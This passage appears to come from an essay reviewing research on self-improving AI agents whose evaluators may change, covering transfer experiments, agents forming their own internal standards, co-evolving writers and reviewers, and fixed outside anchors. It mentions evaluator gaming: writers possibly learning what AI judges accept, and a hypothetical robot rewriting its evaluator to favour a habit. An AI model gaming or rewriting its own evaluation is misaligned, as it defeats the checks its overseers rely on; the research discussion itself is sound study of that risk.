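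The researchers then moved the evolved agents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Over 50 rounds, accuracy rose by 0.63 when the system started with both evolved parts, by 0.62 with only the evolved meta agent, and by 0.10 with only the evolved task agent. This resembles the transplant test suggested for finding which component holds a value, but here the component carried a skill at making improvements. The evaluator supplied the goal in both settings, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the meta agent would also have carried over a goal of its own.

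The agents built evaluators inside themselves. One kept notes on earlier versions, recording that version 55 judged papers with 63% accuracy but was too harsh, and that version 64 had only 61% accuracy but the best balance between accepting and rejecting. The outside evaluator scored only accuracy, so the agent was applying a standard that the official score did not include. It was probably treating balance as a means to higher accuracy, since it planned to combine the strengths of both versions and reach 62% to 64%. Still, a self-modifying agent can acquire new standards in this way without anyone editing the original evaluator.

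### Agents whose evaluators change

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluator, the test problems and the underlying language model out of the agent's reach to improve safety, prevent cheating and make runs comparable. In a further experiment, they let the agent edit the rule that decides which versions will have descendants. This allowed it to change how the system used scores, but not how versions earned them. Agents that started with random selection wrote rules that balanced high scores against trying versions with few descendants. Their average score was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for random selection and 0.53 for the researchers' own rule, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

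*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets evaluators change. It develops agents that write code, papers or proofs alongside agents that review or grade that work, so that each group can improve with the other. The evolving reviewers helped the writers produce papers that were accepted about 1.8 times as often as the baseline's. But a panel of AI judges decided which papers to accept, so the writers may partly have learned which features lead AI judges to accept a paper.

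*VeriEvolve* (2026) describes a system that uses outside standards to limit how its evaluators change. The system keeps each evaluator fixed for a period and replaces it only with a challenger that does well against correct answers held outside the search. For proofs, the standard comes from human grades. The paper describes similar limits in other systems whose evaluators or tests change, including one in which agents develop new mathematical problems while a fixed program checks the proofs.

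These anchors prevent an easy form of rewrite B. If the delivery robot could replace its evaluator only with one that better predicted its owners' judgements, it couldn't raise the lawn's score to 12 just because it usually crosses the lawn. But this works because the final standard is outside the robot. The evaluators the robot can change only forecast that standard, and when it replaces one that forecasts badly, it is correcting an error by the standard the designers chose. This doesn't show what the robot would have done with a standard of its own.

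*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) studies whether coding agents can decide which changes to keep without scores from test problems. Such an agent would have to rely more on its own judgement of its rewrites. Researchers could then give identical agents the same conflict between a habit and a stated standard, and record whether their successors kept the habit or the standard.
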